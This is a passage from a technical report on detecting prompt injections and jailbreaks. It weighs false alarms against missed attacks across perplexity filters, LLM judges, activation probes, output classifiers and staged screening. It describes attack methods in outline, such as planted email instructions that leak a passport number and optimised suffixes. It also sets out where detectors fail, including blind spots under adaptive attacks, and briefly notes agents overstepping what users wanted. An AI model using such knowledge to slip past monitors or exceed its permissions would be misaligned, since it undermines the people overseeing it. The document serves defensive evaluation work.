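The share of inputs that are attacks is the base rate. In the notation above,

precision = b × d / [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

At its middle setting, the imaginary detector catches 900 of 1,000 attacks and flags 9,990 of 999,000 legitimate prompts. Its precision is 900 / 10,890, or 8.3%, so about eleven in twelve flags are false alarms. Catching every attack with the same number of false alarms would raise precision only to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% while still catching 900 attacks would leave about 500 false alarms and raise precision to about 64%. The operator would need a better detector to achieve this, because a stricter threshold alone would also miss more attacks.

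People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge such figures. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of people who have a disease and 99% of people who do not. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

Axelsson then considers a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson cites research on industrial control rooms suggesting that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

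Low precision is a serious problem if people review the flags, but it can be acceptable if the system acts on them automatically. In the cost table, the middle setting is the best choice when a missed attack is as bad as 100 false alarms, even though its precision is 8.3%.

Language-model detectors have the same problem. Shire and Kim calculated that their DeBERTa detector would have a precision of 89.3% if one prompt in ten were an attack and 7.0% if one in 1,000 were.

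The base rate also affects what a detector's score means. Developers often train detectors on roughly equal numbers of attacks and legitimate texts, so even a well-calibrated score is a probability for that mixture. Elkan shows how to convert it to a new base rate b′. In terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

If b is 0.5, a score of 0.99 means the odds that a prompt is an attack are 99 to 1. In traffic where one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the same score means odds of about 1 to 10, or a probability of 9%. An operator who considers a missed attack as bad as 100 false alarms should still flag the prompt, while one who considers it as bad as five should let it through.

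The conversion assumes that only the proportions of attacks and legitimate texts have changed since training, not what each looks like. Unusual legitimate text often breaks that assumption.

### How an average hides a group

Suppose that 2% of an operator's legitimate traffic is unusual text, such as poems, logs and messages in less common languages. The detector flags 30% of it and 0.4% of everything else. The overall false-positive rate is

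0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.4% = 0.99%

Users who send unusual text are 75 times as likely as other users to have a legitimate message flagged, and their messages make up about 60% of the false alarms. The overall false-alarm rate of about 1% hides this difference and looks acceptable to the operator.

Shire and Kim's results contain gaps of this size. Their DeBERTa detector, which flagged 31.4% of the security-related prompts from public collections, flagged only 1.2% of ordinary legitimate ones. Their simpler word-weighting detector varied just as much by subject, with 250 legitimate texts in each group:

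| Subject | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.0% |
| Code | 0.4% |
| Finance | 1.2% |
| Law | 25.2% |

The false alarm rate averages 6.7% over the four subjects, but no single subject has a rate close to that. The legal texts came from cases at the European Court of Human Rights, and formal legal language may share words such as "directives" with injections. The low rate for code shows that technical text does not trigger every detector.

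Raising the threshold does not always help the affected group. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for three detectors, and in all five training runs, none kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of the public security-related prompts. The lowest average flagging rates at that F1 were between 22.6% and 27.7%.

In one training run, DeBERTa gave 62.8% of all the difficult legitimate prompts a score of 0.1 or less and 32.1% a score of 0.9 or more, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 could remove only a few of the false positives. Rescaling the scores to make them more accurate probabilities did not help either, because it left the prompts in the same order.

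An operator could set a separate threshold for each group, such as a higher one for legal documents. The operator would need a reliable way to recognise the group, and the higher threshold would let through more of the attacks that appear in legal documents. The cost rule can justify a higher threshold if attacks are rarer in that group or false alarms do more harm there.

The flagging rate also varied with the source of the prompt. Among the security-related prompts, DeBERTa flagged 37.0% of those from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, but only 4.7% of those from Dolly, a collection of instructions written for training models. A threshold that suits Dolly might therefore work poorly for real users.

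### Thresholds set on the wrong text

In November 2026, Tehabsim and colleagues compared a windowed perplexity filter with four detectors that read the protected model's internal activity: GradSafe, HiddenDetect, a linear probe (a simple trained classifier), and MTK, the detector from the paper on manifold trajectory kinetics. The protected models were four chat models from 2023 and 2024.

For each combination of detector and model, the threshold was set to flag 5% of 200 Dolly prompts. The same threshold was then applied to 500 legitimate prompts from ToxicChat, which contains messages from real users. The table gives the share of these ToxicChat prompts that were flagged.

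| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

The rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 cases. MTK's ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, and windowed perplexity's from 12.2% to 17.4%. Reading the model's internal activity therefore did not remove the problem.

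Chance explains only part of the gap. With 200 calibration prompts, chance could plausibly raise the true rate to about 9%, but most of the results were higher. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on samples of the same size from ToxicChat, its false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts was lower than when they calibrated it on Dolly. They also tested the Dolly thresholds on WildChat, a second collection of real users' messages, and again 19 of 20 rates exceeded 5%. Removing the WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak made little difference, so mislabelled attacks were probably not the main cause.

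Dolly prompts tend to get lower scores than real users' prompts, which leads to a lower threshold. For MTK and the linear probe, this may be partly because Dolly also supplied some of the legitimate text that these detectors use for comparison. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not perfectly.

The low thresholds had also made detection look better. MTK's average detection rate on Llama-2 across twelve families of jailbreaks fell from 96.5% with thresholds set on Dolly to 57.0% with thresholds set on ToxicChat. The linear probe's average on Vicuna fell from 76.5% to 40.3%, and windowed perplexity's fell from 22.6% to 12.1%.

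A detector can seem to have no false alarms because its test prompts were cleaner than those real users write. *Reflex-Guard (2026)* describes a detector whose average score was 0.79 on optimised suffixes but only 0.05 on another family of attacks. Its highest score on 2,000 legitimate prompts was 0.027, so lowering the threshold to 0.03 would catch more of the second family with no false positives on those prompts. But the legitimate prompts all came from AlpacaEval, a curated set of instructions, and real users' prompts could easily score above 0.03.

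An operator can avoid some of this by calibrating on recent traffic from the application, but setting a strict threshold takes a lot of it. With 1,000 prompts, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the ten highest scores. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.05%, the operator would need to see about 6,000 legitimate prompts in a row without a false alarm.

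Real traffic also contains attacks. If they make up 0.1% of it, they could account for all of the highest-scoring 0.05%, and a threshold set there would miss at least half of them. Someone therefore has to read the highest-scoring prompts and remove the attacks before setting the threshold.

### High AUROC, few attacks caught

Tehabsim and colleagues then set thresholds on real users' prompts with a stricter limit of 1% false positives. Each cell below gives the average AUROC over the twelve families, followed by the average detection rate.

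| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.935, 12.5% | 0.962, 17.4% | 0.943, 16.0% | 0.912, 36.9% |
| Linear probe | 0.950, 36.3% | 0.938, 41.6% | 0.881, 28.6% | 0.889, 18.8% |
| GradSafe | 0.937, 22.0% | 0.947, 20.0% | 0.786, 17.8% | 0.806, 21.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893, 7.9% | 0.591, 1.2% | 0.626, 0.8% | 0.930, 26.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.574, 17.1% | 0.595, 16.0% | 0.588, 12.3% | 0.521, 8.5% |

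None of the internal-state detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK had the highest AUROC, 0.962 on Llama-3, but caught only 17.4% of attacks on that model.

Both figures can be true because AUROC compares attacks with all legitimate prompts, while detection at a strict threshold depends only on how they compare with the few highest-scoring ones. For example, if every attack in a family scores above 960 of 1,000 legitimate prompts and below the other 40, the AUROC is 0.96. With a threshold that flags 1% of the legitimate prompts, the detector catches none of these attacks, because they all score below it. Lowering the threshold until it flags 5% puts it below every attack, so the detector catches them all.

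Something very close to this happened with MTK on one family of suffix attacks on Llama-2, where its AUROC was 0.942. At a measured false-positive rate of 5.4% it caught 11.4% of the attacks, and at 7.6% it caught all of them. So a small group of high-scoring legitimate prompts can determine whether a detector misses most of a family of attacks.

On Llama-2, windowed perplexity had an AUROC of 0.574, not far above chance, yet it caught more attacks than MTK at the 1% limit. It gave very high scores to a few kinds of attack, including every example from the suffix family that MTK missed, but was little help with fluent ones. Using both detectors could catch attacks that one of them misses, but many of their false alarms would also add up.

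Averages over attack families hide weaknesses, as averages over users do. At the looser 5% false-alarm limit, 11 of the 16 combinations of internal-state detector and model caught fewer than 20% of the attacks in at least one sizeable family, despite an AUROC of 0.85 or more on that family.

Adding examples of a missed attack family to a detector's reference data can improve detection of that family, but it sometimes lowers detection of others. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of known legitimate and malicious prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of the malicious prompts with examples of the suffix family, detection of that family on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the suffix family from 43.8% to 32.4% and of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. A single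 published detection rate may therefore reflect a lucky choice of reference prompts.

The exact figures may not carry over to newer models. Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect to some of the models they tested, and they counted every jailbreak prompt as an attack, whether or not it would have produced a harmful answer. They used published attacks that nobody had tuned against these detectors. Attackers who know a filter adapt to it, so a measured trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks is a best case.

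## What evidence besides wording and format can separate the two?

Moving a detector's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, an operator needs a score that depends less on how a text looks and more on the request it contains or what it makes the model do. Two harmless messages make useful test cases. In one, a student pastes "The curfew tolls the knell of parting day" and asks about its metre. In the other, an administrator pastes a log full of failed logins and asks whether to worry.

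### Paraphrasing the input

An operator can have a second language model reword each input before it reaches the chatbot. An optimised suffix usually works only as an exact string of tokens, so rewording tends to destroy it, while an ordinary request keeps its meaning.

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* tested this on two versions of Gemini 1.5, a model from 2024. The attacks were instructions, planted in an email, telling the assistant to send the user's passport number to the attacker. Of the three automated methods used to generate them, beam search produces gibberish, while actor-critic and TAP produce readable text. The table shows how often each method's most successful attack worked.

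| Attack method | Flash, no defence | Flash, paraphrased | Pro, no defence | Pro, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 84.4% | 0% | 99.4% | 0.8% |
| Actor-critic | 97.6% | 1% | 98.2% | 0% |
| TAP | 82.4% | 40% | 87.8% | 36.4% |

Paraphrasing almost completely stopped one of the two readable kinds of attack, perhaps because the automated search had also tuned its exact wording. Paraphrasing worked less well on the newer Gemini 2.0, where between 17.6% and 77.4% of attempts still succeeded.

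Paraphrasing did not make the assistant's summaries of harmless emails worse. But a summary hardly depends on exact wording, and the researchers warn that complicated or detailed prompts could suffer in ways their data would not show. Paraphrasing never flags the student's question or the administrator's log, but it can make the answers useless. If the paraphrase of the student's line reads "The evening bell marks the end of the day", the metre is gone and the chatbot can't answer the question. A paraphrase of the administrator's log could drop an address or change an error code.

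The operator could instead use the rewording only as a test and give the chatbot the original. *DoubtProbe* (2026) describes a detector that rebuilds a request from a structured summary and checks what was lost, alongside a direct check of the request's meaning. A poem would lose much of its wording in such a summary, so the test has to check whether the request's purpose was lost.

Another option is to check whether the chatbot responds the same way to several rewordings of an input. This is weaker evidence than it seems. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that models can refuse one version of a harmless prompt and answer another that means nearly the same.

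### Asking a model to judge the input

A language model can also judge whether an input contains an attack. Its instructions can include distinctions that a count of suspicious words can't capture.

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes such a judge, built for an assistant that helps security analysts read logs. Attackers can write some of the text in those logs, for example by putting it in a web request. The judge's instructions are to pass lines that describe a security event, such as a failed login, and to block lines that contain orders for the assistant.

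The judge blocked only 1 of 1,000 harmless log lines and caught 189 of 200 attacks (94.5%). Without it, the assistant's model detected 25% of the attacks. With one false positive in 1,000, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. The attacks may also have been fairly easy to recognise, because the researchers took them all from public collections of harmful requests and placed them inside log entries. An injection about server maintenance would blend in with the log much better.

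A judge that assesses a text's purpose should pass the student's line of verse, since a question about metre is plainly harmless. But judges make mistakes, and Liu's caught only 54% to 78% of injections on the agent benchmarks. Detection also depends on how the judge's instructions describe prompt injection. When Google DeepMind's researchers tried three descriptions, the share of attacks detected ranged from 22.8% to 81.6%. And because the judge reads the same untrusted text as the chatbot, an attacker can try to mislead both.

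Some attackers spread an attack over several messages so that no single message looks harmful. Pratap and colleagues tested a monitor that tries to catch these attacks by scoring the whole conversation. It flagged 306 attacks and 523 clean conversations, a precision of 37%. By the time a conversation contained enough evidence for a high score, the jailbreak had already worked.

### Google DeepMind's comparison

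The same study of Gemini 1.5 compared three detectors on harmless text. The researchers paired 1,000 spam emails that contained no planted instructions with 10 user requests each, for a total of 10,000 summaries.

The perplexity filter's threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless emails. In self-reflection, Gemini itself received a description of prompt injection and judged whether the input contained an injection. The retrieved-data classifier used a separate model to answer a similar question. The table shows the share of all attacks that each detector caught, including attacks that would have failed.

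| Detector | Version | Beam search | Actor-critic | TAP | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Flash | 75% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Perplexity filter | Pro | 68.75% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Self-reflection | Flash | 68.6% | 65.1% | 88.4% | 0% |
| Self-reflection | Pro | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 2% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Flash | 71.1% | 63.6% | 89% | 82.1% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Pro | 95.7% | 97.6% | 96.4% | 31.1% |

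The perplexity filter caught most of the gibberish and none of the readable attacks. Self-reflection did much better on these emails. Most of the attacks it missed on Flash would have failed, and it caught between 91% and 99% of the attacks that would have worked.

On Flash, the retrieved-data classifier flagged harmless emails more often than it flagged two of the three kinds of attack. The researchers attribute this to its training. The classifier was ShieldGemma, which Google had trained to find content that breaks safety policies, and spam probably resembles some of that content. ShieldGemma therefore seems to have reacted to the kind of email rather than to planted instructions. The researchers conclude that a classifier must be trained specifically to find injections to keep false positives low.

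The researchers also warn that no single threshold or window length may suit every topic, because code, web addresses and mathematics have high perplexity. A threshold that flags 1% of spam could flag far more of a programmer's inbox. The filter scores only the email, so the 10 requests per email add no information here either, and the false-positive rate is based on 1,000 texts rather than 10,000.

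Self-reflection worked less well on Gemini 2.0. Attacks still succeeded 18% to 44% of the time, and 26% to 66% of the time when the attacker adapted to the defence.

### Reading the model's internal states

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. Some detectors use these numbers instead of the text because they may reflect the model's interpretation of it.

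The simplest way to use a chatbot's activations as evidence is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability with the same formula as a trained text classifier. The chatbot computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

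During training, the probe's output is averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd token can't get a whole exchange flagged. This should help with a rare word in a poem, but it doesn't help when the subject itself is sensitive. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

*Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem et al., 2026) tested probes on diffusion language models, which start with an answer made of blanks and fill in many at once. One probe used the activations for the prompt and another used those for the blank answer. On the model LLaDA-8B, attacks succeeded 63.3% of the time without a defence, 11.3% with the prompt probe alone and 3.3% with both.

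With both probes, LLaDA refused no questions from a mathematics or a programming benchmark, so unusual notation did not cause false alarms. It refused 15.6% of XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. The probes did not cause most of those refusals, since the model refused 12.2% without them.

Other detectors compare a prompt with known examples. GradSafe pairs the prompt with a compliant reply such as "Sure" and computes the gradient, which describes how the model's internal weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. It then measures how closely this gradient, g, points in the same direction as a reference gradient, r, from known harmful prompts:

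similarity = (g · r) / (|g| × |r|)

The value is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. HiddenDetect similarly compares a prompt's activations with a direction associated with refusals. A question about metre should score low on both, because safety training does not train a model to refuse such questions, but a question about how to make a bomb-shaped cake might score high.

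*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* describes a detector, MTK, that finds the harmless reference prompts closest to a new prompt and records how their ranking changes across the model's layers. A harmless prompt tends to stay near other harmless prompts, while a jailbreak tends to start near harmful requests and move towards harmless ones. On Llama 2, a model from 2023, MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words.

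The 5% rate was for curated instructions, and Tehabsim and colleagues later found much higher rates on messages from real users. A line of eighteenth-century verse may have no close neighbours among the reference prompts.

Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, try to separate a prompt's goal from its framing, meaning the story or role in which the writer presents it. In their account, a model complies with a request if

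ω(F) · (r − b) > U

where r lists the benefits of doing the task, b lists the penalties, ω(F) gives the weight that the framing F puts on each, and U is a threshold. A jailbreak in fluent prose keeps the goal, and therefore r and b, but changes the weights.

One approach trains a small network on pairs of prompts that share a goal but not a framing, or a framing but not a goal, so that it learns to separate the language model's activations into one part for the goal and one for the framing. A detector then flags prompts whose framing is unusual. This addresses attacks that perplexity can't detect, but it could also flag a novelist's harmless question because of the story around it, so an operator would probably have to examine the goal as well.

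Internal-state detectors work only if the operator can access the model's activations or gradients. Several also become almost useless against an attacker who knows the detector and designs the attack to avoid it.

### Checking whether the model's answers agree

A jailbreak sets a model's safety training against its tendency to follow instructions, so the model may refuse on one attempt and comply on the next. Semantic entropy measures such inconsistency. The operator samples several answers to the same prompt, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

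H = −Σ p(C) log p(C)

where p(C) is the share of answers in group C. The table shows some invented results for ten answers.

| Prompt | Answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "What does this log line mean?" | 10 with the same explanation | 0 |
| Jailbreak that works half the time | 5 refusals, 5 that comply in the same way | 0.69 |
| Jailbreak that always works | 10 that comply in the same way | 0 |
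| "Write a poem about dusk" | 10 different poems | 2.30 |

A threshold of 0.5 would catch the unreliable jailbreak, miss the reliable one and flag the request for a poem. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four attempts to have AI systems carry out research on their own, including a project on this kind of detector. That project became a study of the "consistency confound", in which an attack escapes detection because the model keeps giving nearly the same answer.

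Sampling many answers is also expensive. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, use only the first ten tokens of a single answer. Their score is

score = Σ rᵢ × (−log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i of its own answer. The weight rᵢ is larger if removing the token would change the sentence's meaning more, and the weights add up to 1. Answers that begin with a refusal count as failed attacks and don't need a score.

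The detector's threshold is the 75th percentile of harmless prompts, so it flags about a quarter of them by design. On Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024, it caught every successful attack with a precision of 72%, but a third of the test prompts were attacks. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, the precision would be about 0.4%.

The method also depends on the model's safety training, because the conflict that the score measures doesn't arise in a model that complies readily. On Vicuna, a 2023 model with weak safety training, answers to attacks scored slightly lower on average than answers to harmless prompts, and the detector caught only 33% of the attacks.

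### Checking the answer or the action

An output check examines what the model produces, so the form of the input matters much less. For example, an explanation of iambic pentameter is harmless even if the line quoted in the input was highly improbable.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) combined an input classifier with one that checks the answer as the model writes it. The developers generated the training examples from a written set of rules about harmful and permissible content. Cunningham and colleagues later found that some harmful answers look harmless without the question that led to them. They replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the question.

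People paid to attack the two systems found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older one and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate was about half the older system's, but with so few successes the difference could be due to chance. The exchange classifier also needed 50% more computation.

*TrajGuard* (2026) describes an approach that takes less compute and tracks the model's activations as it generates text. The paper reports that this stopped an average of 95% of attacks across 12 attack methods, with a false-positive rate below 1.5%.

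For agents, the operator can check whether the proposed action matches the user's request. This can catch an injection that makes an agent send an ordinary-looking email to the wrong person, which a check for harmful content can't. Google DeepMind researchers gave a classifier the user's request and the agent's proposed action, but not the email the agent had just read. If the user asked for a summary and the agent tries to send a message, the two don't match. A strange email can cause a false alarm only if it changes what the agent does.

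This classifier was the strongest defence in the researchers' tests on Gemini 2.0. Attacks succeeded at most 0.4% of the time, and at most 3% when the attacker adapted to the defence. It is weaker when the attacker's goal resembles the user's. If the user asks the agent to forward work emails, the classifier may miss an injection that changes only the address. It could also block legitimate actions that seem unrelated to the request, and the researchers did not measure how often that happens.

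### Staged screening

The stronger checks are often too slow or expensive to run on everything. In staged screening, a cheap check examines every input and sends only the doubtful ones to a stronger check. If the system blocks an input only when both checks flag it, the rates multiply:

final false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

final detection rate = d₁ × d₂

Here f₁ and d₁ are the rates of the first check, and f₂ and d₂ are the rates of the second check on the inputs the first flagged. A false alarm at the first check only adds some computation, but any attack the first check misses gets through.

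The final system of Cunningham and colleagues uses a linear probe as the first check and a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 as the second. It doesn't multiply the rates exactly as above, because the final decision also uses the probe's score:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The system ran in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges. The classifier therefore cleared about 99% of those the probe had flagged.

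They compare the 0.05% with a rate of 0.38% for the original Constitutional Classifiers. Much of that improvement may have come before the final version, because their table gives 0.073% for a last-generation system and 0.036% for a two-stage system without a probe. The clearest gain from the final version is that it uses 3.5% of the last-generation system's computation.

The refusal rate is very low, but the system screens only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most poems and logs don't involve these weapons, so they should rarely trigger refusals. The rate could still be much higher for chemists and biologists than it is overall.

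Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier that checks a coding agent's actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the files or web pages the agent has read. The first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. The second stage reasons step by step about whatever the first flagged.

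| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false positives but roughly tripled the number of missed attempts at data theft. In the 52 real cases, the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and none of them were attacks. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

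Koutidis and colleagues show that a weak first check can miss many attacks. They put a small language model in front of their judge and sent the judge only the log lines the small model flagged. The typical response time fell from 14 seconds to 0.2, but detection fell from 94.5% to 58%. Having the judge confirm the small model's "harmless" verdicts restored detection to 95%, but took more model calls than running the judge on everything. Putting the change-point detector in front of LLaMA Guard also saved work and led to some missed attacks, but far fewer.

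### What should happen after a flag?

Blocking is the simplest response and the harshest for a user with an unusual but harmless message. There are several milder ones.

**Asking the user** works only if the user reads the question carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic classifier blocked 89%. Testers rejected about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The fall over a session still suggests that frequent false alarms make asking the user much less useful.

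The system can **normalise the input** by paraphrasing a flagged message or removing suspicious characters. Most requests still make sense afterwards, but the student's question about metre doesn't.

When a web page or file looks like an injection, Claude Code passes it to the agent with a warning to treat it as suspect and follow the user's request. A false alarm then does very little harm, because the agent can still read a legitimate poem or log that was flagged.

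An assistant that has read a suspicious email can lose permission to send messages and still summarise the email. Koutidis and colleagues restrict the assistant whether or not anything is flagged. It can choose only from a short list of actions, such as blocking an address or quarantining a file, and separate software writes the command. An attacker could still trick it into blocking the wrong address, but not into running an arbitrary program.

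**A system can let the agent try again after a block.** When Claude Code blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user. Suppose a session contains 200 checked actions, each with an independent 0.4% chance of a false positive. Ending the session at the first block would cut off about 55% of harmless sessions, which is too many. If each retry had a 30% chance of another false positive (an invented figure), only about 7% of harmless sessions would reach three blocks in a row.

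The operator can send the input to a person. A careful reviewer can use context that no detector has, but the user has to wait and the operator has to pay for the reviewer's time.

The cost rule for flagging needs one change to compare these responses, because a milder response may not stop every attack that the detector flags. If it stops a share s of them, flagging does more good than harm overall as long as the false-positive rate f satisfies

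f < [b / (1 − b)] × d × s × C_M / C_F

where b is the base rate, d is the detection rate, and C_M and C_F are the costs of a missed attack and a false alarm. The table assumes that one input in 1,000 is an attack, that the detector catches 90% of attacks, and that a missed attack is as bad as wrongly blocking 20 messages. The other figures are also invented, except that the share for asking the user comes from Anthropic's experiment.

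| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Flagged attacks stopped | Highest tolerable false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 1 | 100% | 1.8% |
| Ask the user | 0.1 | 14% | 2.5% |
| Normalise | 0.3 | 60% | 3.6% |
| Send to a person | 0.2 | 95% | 8.6% |
| Restrict tools | 0.05 | 70% | 25% |
| Run a stronger check | 0.05 | 90% | 32% |

A false alarm does a tenth as much harm when the system asks the user as when it blocks the message, but asking barely raises the tolerable false-alarm rate because users stop so few attacks. Restricting tools and running a stronger check allow a much looser threshold because they do little harm to legitimate messages and still stop most attacks. These rates are upper limits, and the best threshold will usually be stricter.

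The rule also doesn't account for how many messages people can review. With a million messages and a false-positive rate of 8.6%, reviewers would have to read about 87,000 flagged messages to find 900 attacks. Most operators could therefore have people review only the few messages that remain doubtful after a stronger automatic check.
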